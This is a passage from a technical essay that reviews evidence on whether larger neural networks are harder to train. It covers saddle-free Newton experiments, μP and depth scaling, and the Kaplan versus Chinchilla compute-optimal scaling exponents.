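Only one experiment bears directly on network size, a comparison of three optimisers on the shrunken images. Pascanu and colleagues trained networks with 5, 25 and 50 hidden units (roughly 600, 2,800 and 5,600 parameters) using minibatch gradient descent with momentum, damped Newton's method, and saddle-free Newton. They tried about 80 random combinations of settings for gradient descent, and chose the best of six damping values at every step for the other two methods.

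On a network with 5 hidden units, all three methods reached about the same training error. On one with 50, saddle-free Newton reached a considerably lower error than gradient descent and damped Newton. Dauphin and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10. Gradient descent and damped Newton also finished with fairly large negative curvature, while saddle-free Newton had removed most of it. Both teams concluded that larger networks have exponentially more saddle points and that the two older methods had stopped near one.

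This is suggestive, but the gap could have other causes. On the largest network, gradient descent did best with one image at a time and a learning rate of 0.015. The search for these settings covered the learning rate, momentum and minibatch size, but not a schedule for lowering the rate during training. Steps based on single images are noisy, and at a constant learning rate this noise can keep gradient descent hovering above a minimum even with no saddle point nearby. Saddle-free Newton used all the images at every step, so it had no such noise.

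Damped Newton is the better comparison because it also used all the images, so noise can't explain why it fell behind too. But the largest damping value available was 1. If the most negative curvature was ever below −1, none of the values would have kept the method from stepping uphill, so its failure might be partly due to the limited choice of damping values.

Even if saddle points caused the whole gap between the methods, the gap would not measure how training compute grows with model size. The comparison across sizes shows the lowest error each method reached, not the compute each needed to reach a given error. It also covers only three sizes, the largest with under 6,000 parameters, which is a weak basis for estimating an exponent.

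The training curves plot error against epochs, but an epoch of saddle-free Newton takes far more computation than an epoch of gradient descent. According to Oldewage, Clarke and Hernández-Lobato (2023), in *Series of Hessian-Vector Products for Tractable Saddle-Free Newton Optimisation of Neural Networks*, multiplying the Hessian by a vector takes about one extra forward and backward pass. Building the whole Hessian that way takes one multiplication per parameter, or about 5,600 for the largest network. One epoch of saddle-free Newton would then take as much computation as thousands of epochs of gradient descent, and the ratio grows in proportion to the number of parameters, N. Finding the eigenvalues takes a number of operations that grows with N³, so the computation per step of the exact method grows much faster than linearly with model size.

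The exponential number of saddle points doesn't prove that they are the obstacle either. A training run follows one path and may pass near only a few of them. Their number also doesn't determine how long the run stays near each one, and a saddle point with many downward directions has many ways out. The same theory also predicts that poor local minima are exponentially rare in large networks, which is encouraging for training them.

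### Deeper and recurrent networks

Dauphin and colleagues also tried an approximate version of saddle-free Newton on two harder problems. This version uses the Lanczos method to find a small set of directions in which the Hessian is largest, then applies the exact formula within those directions instead of the full space.

One test problem was a deep autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It had seven hidden layers and was a standard benchmark for optimisers. Ordinary training on full-size MNIST digits stalled at a mean squared error of 1.0. Dauphin and colleagues then switched to saddle-free Newton with 500 directions, and the error fell to 0.57. The best earlier result was 0.69, from Hessian-free optimisation.

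The earlier result of 0.69 came from Hessian-free optimisation, which uses a curvature matrix despite its name. That matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the method can't deliberately follow negative curvature. Much of the improvement from 1.0 to 0.57 may therefore have come from better scaling of the steps rather than from escaping a saddle point, though the comparison is loose because the two methods started from different places. The approximation also covers mainly the directions of strongest curvature, whereas the argument about plateaus concerns the weakest.

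The other problem was training a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and carries information from each item to the next. The network had 120 hidden units and predicted text one character at a time. Dauphin and colleagues picked the best of 64 settings for gradient descent and trained until progress stopped. When they switched to saddle-free Newton, the error dropped significantly, and the resulting network had fewer negative curvatures. They also tried switching to a damped Newton method at the same point, without much success.

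This is better evidence for saddle points than the autoencoder result, because damped Newton also uses curvature to rescale its steps. But it comes from one small network, and Dauphin and colleagues wrote only that gradient descent was "possibly around a saddle point". Neither experiment varied network size.

### What became of saddle-free Newton

The method never became a standard way to train networks, and the first reason was the amount of computation it required. *Saddle-free Hessian-free Optimization* (2015) called computational complexity the method's main problem a year after it was introduced. The Lanczos method reduced the computation but can be numerically unstable. *Low Rank Saddle Free Newton* (2020) replaced the Hessian with a simpler approximation built from a limited number of directions. According to Oldewage and colleagues, that version can behave badly at the start of training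 and needs very small steps when the gradients are noisy.

Oldewage and colleagues approximate the full |H| without computing the Hessian or its eigenvalues. Just as the absolute value of a number is the square root of its square, |H| is the positive square root of H². They wrote the inverse of this square root as an infinite sum, where each additional term requires multiplying the Hessian by a vector twice. Keeping only the first several terms gives a usable optimiser that needs a fixed number of extra passes through the network per step.

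The sum converges slowly, especially in the low-curvature directions where it matters most. It needs about 10,000 terms for a direction with a hundredth of the largest curvature, so Oldewage and colleagues sped it up with a mathematical shortcut. They tested the optimiser on several problems, including an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10. It performed comparably to Adam and to KFAC, a well-known method that approximates curvature with a matrix that has no negative eigenvalues, but it didn't consistently beat either.

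If saddle points were the main obstacle in those problems, an optimiser designed to escape them should have had a clear advantage. The result is evidence against the 2014 view, but it is not decisive, because a shortened sum may handle weakly curved directions poorly.

This view is still common. *Saddle Point Evasion via Curvature-Regularized Gradient Dynamics* (Mudrik, Kaminer and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that saddle points are "the dominant obstacle to reliable convergence" in high dimensions. There is also recent evidence that they can stop a modern optimiser. In *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall*, Podorozhny (2026) trained a network of about 200,000 parameters to reproduce a single image. Adam's rescaling cut the condition number from about 54,000 to 61, so ill-conditioning was no longer much of a problem, but Adam still stalled at a point with negative curvature.

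A method that can move along negative curvature got past the saddle point where Adam stalled. After two hours, its squared error was about 50,000 times smaller than Adam's was after 70 minutes and a million steps. This result distinguishes the effect of saddle points from that of ill-conditioning more clearly than the 2014 experiments did. But both versions of the image already looked identical to the original. Podorozhny also computed every gradient from the whole image, so the experiment lacked the minibatch noise that might have pushed Adam off the saddle.

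## The case that larger networks are easier to train

In 2014, the year of the two saddle-point papers, other researchers reported that networks were often easier to fit when they were larger than the task required. Researchers soon treated the saddle-point work as further evidence for this view, because it predicted that poor local minima are rare in large networks. *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks* (2015), a theoretical study of networks with more units than they need, cites Dauphin and colleagues among the signs that "larger networks may indeed be easier to train".

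### More hidden units than the task needs

Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014), in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*, gave a short argument for the extreme case, where the number of units in the last hidden layer, n, is at least the number of training examples, m. If all the weights below the output layer are frozen at random values, each example produces a fixed list of n numbers, and only the output layer's weights are trained. This means solving m equations in n unknowns for each output. A solution almost certainly exists, because the responses of random nonlinear units to one example are very unlikely to be an exact weighted sum of their responses to the others. The problem is also convex, so it has no saddle points and no poor local minima. At the other extreme, a network with a single unit can have exponentially many local minima.

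Livni and colleagues took this to suggest that training gets easier as a network grows larger than necessary, but they stressed that the argument covers only enormous networks, which would overfit. For the argument to cover the 1.2 million images in Dauphin and Bengio's experiment, the hidden layer would need 1.2 million units, 80 times as many as their largest network had. Convexity doesn't guarantee fast training either, since gradient descent can be very slow on a convex function with a high condition number.

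Their experiment used networks of more ordinary sizes. They passed random inputs through a random network with 60 hidden units, then trained new networks with 60, 120, 240 and 480 hidden units to reproduce its outputs. Gradient descent converged in far fewer iterations in the larger networks. Since 60 units are enough to reproduce the outputs perfectly, the extra units must have helped by making a solution easier to find. But an iteration with 480 units takes eight times as much computation as one with 60, so the reduction in computation is smaller than the reduction in iterations.

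### Memorising random labels

Dauphin and Yoshua Bengio had found that gradient descent did worse than crude memorisation. Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues tested memorisation directly in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels, so that a network could reduce its training error only by memorising each image's label.

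Zhang and colleagues trained standard networks on random labels, using the same learning rates as for the true labels. The networks learned all or nearly all of the random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, a larger network learned 95.2 percent of over a million random labels from 1,000 categories, again without retuning.

The smallest CIFAR-10 network is a good comparison with Dauphin and Bengio's 2013 experiment because it had 24 parameters per image, and their largest network had 25. The CIFAR-10 network had one hidden layer of 512 units and about 1.2 million parameters for 50,000 images. It learned 99.3 percent of the random labels. Guessing would get 10 percent right, so the network memorised nearly 90 labels per hidden unit, while the crude method memorises one.

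This figure is an average over all the units, not the return on the last one added, and a label from ten categories takes less capacity to store than a label from a thousand. Even so, gradient descent can clearly do much better than crude memorisation. The poor return in 2013 probably came more from the sigmoid units, the precomputed features or the learning rates than from a general weakness of gradient descent.

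Zhang and colleagues didn't compare networks of different sizes, so their result doesn't show how training effort changes with size. They mainly wanted to know why networks that can memorise noise still do well on new images, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) builds on their result to study the same question.

### Fewer steps to the same loss

A simple test of Bengio's conjecture is to compare the losses of smaller and larger networks trained on the same number of tokens. Compute per token is proportional to network size, so the compute needed to reach a fixed loss grows faster than linearly with size only if a larger network needs more tokens to reach that loss. If it does, the larger network must have a higher loss than the smaller one after some equal number of tokens.

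Kaplan and colleagues found the opposite in language models. The number of steps needed to reach a given loss fell steeply as the models grew, and the number of tokens fell by a factor of almost 100 between the smallest model and a very large one. They fitted the training curves with

L(N, S) = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

where S is the number of steps with very large batches. To reach a loss of 3.0, a model with 100 million parameters needs about 17,800 steps by this formula, and one with 1 billion needs about 3,700. The larger model uses twice the compute for ten times the size.

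The larger model reaches 3.0 sooner because its loss is falling toward a lower limit, 2.35 instead of 2.80. The second term, which describes the progress of training, does not contain N, so in this formula size neither speeds up optimisation nor slows it down. This still counts against the conjecture, which requires the second term to grow with N.

Kaplan and colleagues also suggested that the eigenvalues of the Hessian, which measure the curvature of the loss, have roughly the same distribution at every model size. They reasoned that the loss may be roughly quadratic late in training, so that the rate at which it falls depends on these eigenvalues, and the same rate fitted every model size. A distribution independent of size would conflict with Bengio's explanation, which requires the eigenvalues to spread out as networks grow. But Kaplan and colleagues inferred the distribution from training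 curves and did not measure any Hessians.

Later work agrees, though not all of it is independent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the finding based on the 2020 data, while *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) adds new measurements. A language model's loss falls quickly at first, then the fall slows abruptly. In larger models, this slowdown comes at a lower loss, and the loss then falls faster on logarithmic scales. Better learning could explain the faster fall, but so could a lower limit on the loss, because the same absolute gain is a bigger proportion of a smaller loss.

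### Why wide networks can look worse than they are

Wider networks sometimes finish with a higher training loss than narrower ones. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) traced this to settings that don't suit the width. In one of its experiments, which used networks with two hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate changed about tenfold as the width increased from 256 to 8,192 units per layer. The narrowest network's best rate made the widest one perform very badly or diverge. Transformers, the usual kind of language model, had the same problem.

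A toy network shows the cause. It has one input, one output and n hidden units that pass on whatever they receive:

f(x) = (v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + vₙuₙ) x

In the standard setup, the input weights u start at a typical size of 1 and the output weights v at 1/√n, which keeps the initial output moderate at any width. One step of gradient descent adds θu to each v and θv to each u, where θ is proportional to the learning rate. Changing the output weights shifts the sum by θ(u₁² + … + uₙ²), which is about θn. Changing the input weights shifts it by θ(v₁² + … + vₙ²), which is only about θ.

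At width 8,192, a step moves the output 32 times as far as it does at width 256. Making the learning rate inversely proportional to width keeps the output from growing too large, but the input weights then contribute almost nothing, so no single learning rate suits both layers of a very wide network.

So Bengio had a point about curvature. The steepest curvature does rise with the number of units, here as in the simplified sigmoid network. But it rises by a known rule, so experimenters can correct for it before training starts. The maximal-update parametrisation, or μP, is a set of such corrections. For a network of width n, it changes the standard setup as follows:

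| Weights | Starting variance | Learning rate in gradient descent | Learning rate in Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | unchanged | multiplied by n | unchanged |
| Between hidden layers | unchanged | unchanged | divided by n |
| Output | divided by n | divided by n | divided by n |

In the toy network, the two layers then contribute equally to the change in the output, and the change is the same at every width. (Transformers need one more adjustment, to the scale of the attention scores.)

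With μP, the best learning rate for a CIFAR-10 network of width 128 was also the best at width 8,192. Wider networks had lower loss throughout training, so they needed fewer tokens or images to reach any given loss. Without μP, wider networks did not always have this advantage. Even at its best learning rate, a transformer of width 8,192 with the standard setup did worse than the same transformer with μP.

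Comparing widths in the standard setup can therefore produce the effect Bengio described, and Dauphin and Bengio may well have seen it, since they chose from only two starting learning rates. μP doesn't remove every source of ill-conditioning, though, because it sets one learning rate for each layer and so can't even out differences in curvature between directions within a layer. Those differences gave the simplified sigmoid network its condition number of 25H + 1.

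The method also works on large models. *Tensor Programs V* took settings tuned on a model with 40 million parameters, used them unchanged on one with 6.7 billion, and beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7 percent as much compute as the training run. Kaplan and colleagues had used a rule of thumb that lowered the learning rate from about 0.0013 for a million parameters to 0.00035 for a billion. They expected the rule could be improved and suspected that width mattered.

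Larger models may also be easier to tune. Lourie and colleagues tried random combinations of settings on language models of several sizes and counted how many came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss. The share rose from 7.9 percent at 4 million parameters to 28.1 percent at 134 million. At those rates, a 95 percent chance of finding at least one such combination requires 37 random tries with the small model and 10 with the large one.

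That doesn't contradict *Tensor Programs V*, because good settings can become more common even as the best learning rate changes. But the larger models also trained on more data, and Lourie and colleagues found that sensitivity dropped clearly only when parameters and data grew together, so size was not the only cause. They also thought the effect of scale might differ under μP.

### Depth and batch size

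Networks also grow by adding layers. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, so a deeper network sums more contributions. *Don't be lazy* (2025) compared ways of shrinking each contribution as the number of layers rises. The best one, CompleteP, divides it by the number of layers. Dividing by the square root of the number of layers did worse than plain μP.

The results include two models that differ greatly in shape but have about 1.5 billion parameters each:

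| Layers | Width | Loss with μP | Loss with CompleteP | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1,984 | 2.302 | 2.286 | 11.8% |
| 179 | 832 | 2.386 | 2.330 | 34.4% |

The deep model's loss is 0.084 higher than the wide model's with μP, but only 0.044 higher with CompleteP. So about half of the deep model's disadvantage came from poorly scaled settings. The other half may come from settings that still aren't right, or deep, narrow networks may be harder to train even with the right settings.

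Depth also affects how well extra machines can speed up training. Bengio had worried that they would help little, because steps have to run one after another. Larger batches are a way around this, since many machines can process different examples at once and training may need fewer steps. Beyond a certain batch size, however, adding examples hardly reduces the number of steps. *The Effect of Network Width on the Performance of Large-batch Training* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) compared networks with the same number of parameters and found that wide, shallow ones could usually use larger batches than narrow, deep ones before training slowed down.

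Chen and colleagues attributed this to how much gradients differ between examples. If every example gives nearly the same gradient, averaging a thousand of them is hardly better than using one. They proved that, in simple networks, gradients become more diverse with width and less diverse with depth. For language models, Kaplan and colleagues found that the largest useful batch depends on the loss the model has reached and not directly on the model's size. Deeper networks might gain less from extra machines, but neither result suggests that wider ones do.

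### One training curve for several sizes

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found that training curves keep the same shape as networks grow. They trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters on chess games and on small generated images, giving each model the number of tokens that makes the best use of compute for its size. The shape of the curves would change if larger networks spent a growing share of their training on plateaus.

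They then rescaled the curves by subtracting the estimated loss of a perfect model, dividing the remainder by its value at the end of training, and plotting the result against the fraction of training completed. The curves for all the sizes coincided. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the curves for different sizes varied even less late in training than repeated runs of one model did.

The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues explains why. When parameters and tokens are in their best proportion, the size penalty and the training penalty shrink together as models grow. After a fraction x of its training, a model's excess loss is

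(r·x^(−β) + 1) / (r + 1)

times its final value, where r = α/β. The size of the model has dropped out. With both exponents at one third, every model has 1.5 times its final excess loss after an eighth of its training.

The curves no longer matched when Qiu and colleagues, using a simpler kind of network, dropped μP and gave networks of every width the same learning rate. They separated even at small sizes, where the final losses were almost the same. Poor scaling of the learning rate can therefore make large networks seem to train differently even when it does little harm to the final loss.

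This is good evidence that plateaus don't take up a larger share of training as networks grow, at least over an eightfold range of sizes. It is weaker evidence against the conjecture as a whole. If every stage of training took twice as many tokens in a network ten times larger, the best length of training would grow too, and plotting progress as a fraction of that length would hide the slowdown.

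### The compute needed to reach one loss

How much the compute needed for a fixed loss changes with size depends on the fitted formula, and the rounded exponents used earlier were only for illustration. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, refitted the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to their own language models, which had 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters:

L(N, D) = 1.75 + 500/N^0.34 + 710/D^0.31

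Suppose the target is a loss of 2.6. The two penalties can then add up to 0.85. Subtracting the size penalty leaves the amount allowed for the training penalty, which determines the number of tokens:

D = (710 / (0.85 − 500/N^0.34))^(1/0.31)

Multiplying by 6N gives the compute.

| Parameters | Tokens needed | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | never reaches 2.6 | – |
| 200 million | 2.9 trillion | 3.5 × 10²¹ |
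| 500 million | 78 billion | 2.3 × 10²⁰ |
| 1.2 billion | 22 billion | 1.6 × 10²⁰ |
| 10 billion | 6.3 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ |
| 100 billion | 3.8 billion | 2.3 × 10²¹ |
| 1 trillion | 3.1 billion | 1.9 × 10²² |

As in the earlier example, compute first falls and then rises as the model grows. Here the minimum is at about 1.2 billion parameters. Beyond that size, the number of tokens needed keeps falling, but it can't go below 2.7 billion, which even an infinitely large model would need. With the number of tokens almost constant, compute grows almost in proportion to size. Going from 10 to 100 billion parameters takes 6 times the compute, and going from 100 billion to a trillion takes 8 times.

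The factor can get close to 10 but never exceed it. At any point on the curve, compute grows as N raised to the power

1 − (α × size penalty) / (β × training penalty)

which is always below 1.

That conclusion depends on the formula's assumption that size never hurts. The number 710 is the same for every model, and the predicted loss always falls as N rises, so no positive coefficients could produce growth faster than linear. The rows for 100 billion and a trillion parameters are also far outside the data. They describe models trained on less than one token per 25 parameters, which nobody would do in practice.

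A small change to the formula would reverse the result. If the coefficient 710 grew as N^0.05, compute would eventually grow as N^1.16. Yet across the range of sizes that Videau and colleagues trained, from 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters, the training penalty at a given number of tokens would rise by only 20 percent. It therefore matters whether the effect of data depends on model size.

### Whether size makes data more useful

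Videau and colleagues examined this using Farseer, a set of 404 language-model training runs. The runs cover 25 model sizes, from 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters, and use 1 to 512 billion training tokens. Around each run, the researchers fitted a smooth surface to the losses of neighbouring runs and estimated the mixed derivative, ∂²L/∂N∂D, which measures how the benefit of an extra token changes as the model grows. If size and data act independently, as Hoffmann and colleagues' formula assumes, this derivative is zero everywhere.

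The estimates were not zero, and they were mostly negative. An extra token lowers the loss more in a larger model, and an extra parameter lowers it more in a model with more data. Videau and colleagues captured this by adding one exponent to the formula:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1 this is the old formula, and with k below 1 the mixed derivative is negative. The best fit to the Farseer runs had k = 0.41 and cut the average error in predicting the loss of larger models from 1.48 to 0.47 percent. According to this fit, going from 20 to 40 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.048 in a model with 100 million parameters and by 0.060 in one with 1 billion.

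The negative mixed derivative alone can't show that larger networks are easier to train, because it is also compatible with the 2013 conjecture that training makes less and less use of a larger network. A network that learns slowly has more left to learn, so each extra token may help it more, even though the conjecture might seem to imply the opposite. In the old formula, less efficient training would appear as B growing with N, which would also make the mixed derivative negative.

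The fitted values partly support both:

| Parameters | Loss after 20 billion tokens | Loss with unlimited tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.17 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| 1 billion | 1.01 | 0.70 | 0.31 |

The larger model is further from its own limit, so in that sense it leaves more of its capacity unused, as Dauphin and Bengio believed. But it also has the lower loss, which is what matters for the compute needed to reach a fixed loss. The exponent k does not affect how this compute grows with size, because fixing the loss also fixes the sum inside the brackets. The earlier calculation therefore applies with new coefficients, and compute again grows more slowly than linearly with size.

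The strength of the interaction varied between datasets. For models trained on code and for Hoffmann and colleagues' original runs, k was between 0.77 and 0.90, much closer to independence. Videau and colleagues thought part of this variation might come from each group's choice of learning rates and batch sizes, since poor choices can distort the apparent interaction.

The new formula still assumes that making a model larger never raises its loss. Videau and colleagues rejected an alternative partly because it would have let the loss rise with size when a very large model had little data. Direct comparisons of models after equal amounts of training are better evidence of whether it does. Larger models did better in the language-model runs of Kaplan and colleagues and in the μP experiments, but worse in the standard setup, where the settings did not suit their width.

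## The case that cost outgrows size because larger models need more data

A larger model can reach a given loss with fewer tokens, but developers usually build larger models to reach a lower loss. Doing that efficiently takes more text as well as more parameters, so training compute grows faster than model size, even if larger networks are no harder to optimise.

### Dividing a budget between parameters and tokens

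The argument starts from the loss formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, which Villalobos (2023), in *Scaling laws literature review*, traces to slightly earlier work by Rosenfeld and colleagues:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Suppose the budget C = 6ND is fixed. Making the model 1 percent larger then leaves about 1 percent fewer tokens to train it on. The size penalty A/N^α falls by about α percent, and the training penalty B/D^β rises by about β percent. Growing the model is worthwhile until the gain and the loss cancel:

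α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Solving for D shows that the best number of tokens grows as N^(α/β). Compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute-optimal cost grows as

C ∝ N^(1 + α/β)

Most papers state the same result by giving the best model size as a function of training cost C. Model size grows as C^a, with a = β/(α + β), so cost grows as model size to the power 1/a.

Because α and β are both positive, 1/a is always greater than 1, so compute-optimal training cost grows faster than model size in any formula of this kind. The two exponents determine how much faster. If they are equal, tokens grow in proportion to parameters and cost grows as N².

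The coefficients A and B don't affect the exponent, but they set the number of tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculates that the familiar ratio of 20 requires B to be about 2.85 times A when both exponents are 0.35. Raising B by 10 percent would then raise the ratio by 31 percent.

Larger models "need" more data only in the sense that a developer who trained one without the extra tokens would have got a lower loss by spending the same compute on a smaller model and more text.

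### Three estimates and one large test

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a in three ways:

- They trained each model size for four different lengths and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. This gave a = 0.50.
- They fixed nine budgets, between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ operations, and trained models of many sizes on each. For every budget, the loss plotted against model size formed a valley, and the bottom of the valley marked the best size. This gave 0.49.
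- They fitted the loss formula to all the runs and calculated a from its exponents. This gave 0.46.

Two years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had estimated that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should use most of it for a larger model and only about double the amount of training data.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an existing model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, did better on almost every task. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 percent, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher.

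That comparison is convincing evidence that Gopher was too large for its compute budget. It is much weaker evidence about the exponent, because it covers only one budget and can't show how the best size changes between budgets. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed that the best size fell somewhat below a straight power law at their largest budgets. If that bend continued, the cost exponent would rise above 2.

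Their third estimate differed from the other two. For Gopher's budget, it gives an optimal model size of only 40 billion parameters, with about 59 tokens per parameter. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt by Besiroglu and colleagues, refitted the formula to 240 of the original data points. The new constants, also used in Pearce and Song's *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), give a = 0.51. With these constants, the optimal model for Gopher's budget has about 72 billion parameters and 18 tokens per parameter, which is very close to Chinchilla.

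### Why Kaplan and colleagues found a different exponent

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule had skewed Kaplan and colleagues' results. A training run usually lowers its learning rate towards the end, which reduces the loss. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so a model that they judged early in training hadn't yet benefited from the lower rate.

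Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested the explanation. They trained models with 5 to 901 million parameters in a close imitation of the 2020 setup, then corrected one thing after another. They did this on two datasets:

| Setup | a, OpenWebText2 | a, RefinedWeb | Cost exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the 2020 setup | 0.864 | 0.835 | 1.20 |
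| Also counting the last layer | 0.699 | 0.706 | 1.42 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.603 | 0.602 | 1.66 |
| Also matching the decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 | 1.75 |
| Tuning for each size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 | 2.01 |

(The first row is well above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' raw estimate was 0.88. They arrived at 0.73 by correcting for batch size afterwards. Porian and colleagues got 0.72 when they imitated that correction too.)

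The last layer converts the network's internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of both the parameter count N and the compute. The omission is only about 10 percent for a large model, but it reaches about 90 percent for the smallest ones. Small models therefore looked much smaller than they were, and the best size seemed to grow faster with compute than it did.

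During warm-up, at the start of training, the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model a warm-up of 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens. At small compute budgets, that was longer than an entire ideal training run. Small models had to be trained on extra tokens to complete it, which left less compute for parameters. As budgets grew, the number of tokens hardly needed to increase, so nearly all the additional compute went into model size.

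Batch size had a similar effect. With half a million tokens in every step, a small compute budget allows only a few hundred steps. When Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, the learning rate and one of the optimiser's averaging settings separately for each model size, the exponent was about one half.

Matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each run made little difference to the exponent, and the last row of the table shows an exponent of one half with no decay at all. Hoffmann and colleagues had the right exponent, but they were wrong to attribute the disagreement to the decay.

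The 2020 setup hurt the small models most, so cost seemed to grow too slowly with model size. The 2013 experiment by Dauphin and Bengio may have had the opposite error, with badly chosen learning rates holding back the large networks and making cost seem to grow too fast. An exponent measured across model sizes therefore depends on how well the experimenters trained the models at each size.

### What counts as a parameter

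Pearce and Song attribute most of the disagreement to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out two vocabulary tables, the one for input tokens and the last layer. In a model with about 10 million other parameters, these tables hold about half the total.

Pearce and Song used the refitted formula, in which a is 0.51, to simulate training curves for 20 models in the size range that Kaplan and colleagues had studied. When they measured size without the vocabulary tables, the simulated data gave an exponent of 0.78, compared with 0.74 using the original constants. They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. Those runs gave an exponent of 0.49 with the tables included and 0.74 without them.

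Counting plays a smaller role in Porian and colleagues' figures, accounting for less than half of the total change. This is partly because they started from the uncorrected figure, whereas Pearce and Song set out to explain 0.73, which had already been corrected for the batch-size problem. Porian and colleagues also added only the output table to N, while Pearce and Song added both tables.

A study from October 2026 shows the effect of counting especially clearly. Saunders, Ren and He (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, trained language models whose units send only zeros and ones to each other, as a way to save energy. Vocabulary tables made up between 15 and 67 percent of the parameters. All three rows below describe the same training runs:

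| Vocabulary tables included in N | a | Cost exponent | Best tokens per parameter, smallest to largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.748 | 1.34 | 25.1 to 4.7 |
| Output table only | 0.624 | 1.60 | 9.2 to 4.1 |
| Both | 0.556 | 1.80 | 4.9 to 3.5 |

Changing how parameters are counted shifts the exponent by almost the full difference between Kaplan's result and Hoffmann's. The count in the second row best reflects the computation performed, since looking up an input token takes almost none. The vocabulary tables grow only in proportion to a network's width, while the rest of the network grows roughly with the cube of the width. The vocabulary therefore affects exponents measured on small models, but in very large models the tables hardly matter and the three exponents have to converge.

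The estimated exponent can also depend on very few points. Saunders and colleagues had four compute budgets, the largest 10¹⁹ operations. Fitting two of them gives a = 0.454, three give 0.537 and all four give 0.556, so the cost exponent, 1/a, falls from 2.2 to 1.8 as budgets are added.

### Is the exponent exactly 2?

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that it is, for any language model of the present kind. They divide the excess loss into three parts:

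- One part comes from limited width. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts interfere with one another. This part shrinks as 1/width.
- Another comes from limited depth. The layers make partly independent errors, which average out, and this part shrinks as 1/depth.
- The last comes from unfinished training. It shrinks as D^(−1/3), because of the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities.

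Parameters grow as width² × depth. If a network keeps its proportions as it grows, width and depth both grow as N^(1/3), and the first two parts together shrink as N^(−1/3). So α and β are both one third, tokens grow in proportion to parameters, and the cost grows as N². Changing the data or the architecture would change only the coefficients.

Some evidence supports this. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a training exponent of 0.28 and the later refit gave 0.37, on either side of one third. Liu and Gore got a good fit to the 404 Farseer runs with both exponents fixed at one third, and the best model size grew roughly as C^(1/2).

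But Videau and colleagues got a different answer from the same runs when they found the best division between parameters and tokens at each budget using their estimates of the loss's slopes, which assume no formula. The best number of tokens per parameter fell as C^(−0.14). Because D/N grows as C^(1 − 2a), a is 0.57 and the cost grows as N^1.75. When extrapolated to ten times the compute, their coupled formula and the older one give numbers of tokens per parameter that differ about tenfold.

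Videau and colleagues didn't find the same trend everywhere. On their own runs, the fitted exponents imply that tokens per parameter should rise with compute, with *a* = 0.46 and a cost exponent of 2.16. They concluded that the trend's direction depends on the data and the architecture, which is hard to reconcile with universal exponents.

One reason for the spread is that, for a given amount of compute, loss changes little near the best model size. With both exponents at one third, a model twice the best size, trained on half as many tokens, has an excess loss only 2.7 percent above the minimum. Small errors in the measured losses can therefore shift the estimated best size a lot. For the same reason, a formula with fixed exponents can fit well even if those exponents are wrong. Liu and Gore present universality as a hypothesis that needs further testing.

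Results from outside language are mixed too. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) studied models of particle jets, the sprays of particles from collisions. Models trained from scratch did best when parameters and data grew in balance. With pretraining on a mixture of other jets, the best division shifted strongly towards data, which means a cost exponent above 2. For models that read molecules written as text, *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026) found that the best number of tokens per parameter falls as compute grows, which means an exponent below 2. The molecular models had budgets of only 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations, where counting and tuning distort results the most.

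Two other studies of language models imply that cost grows with model size to a power close to 2. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that 10 to 12 tokens per parameter was best, with no significant trend as compute grew. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained 988 models in which they could vary how much text a token covers. Data grew as C^0.475, so a is about 0.525 and the power is about 1.9.

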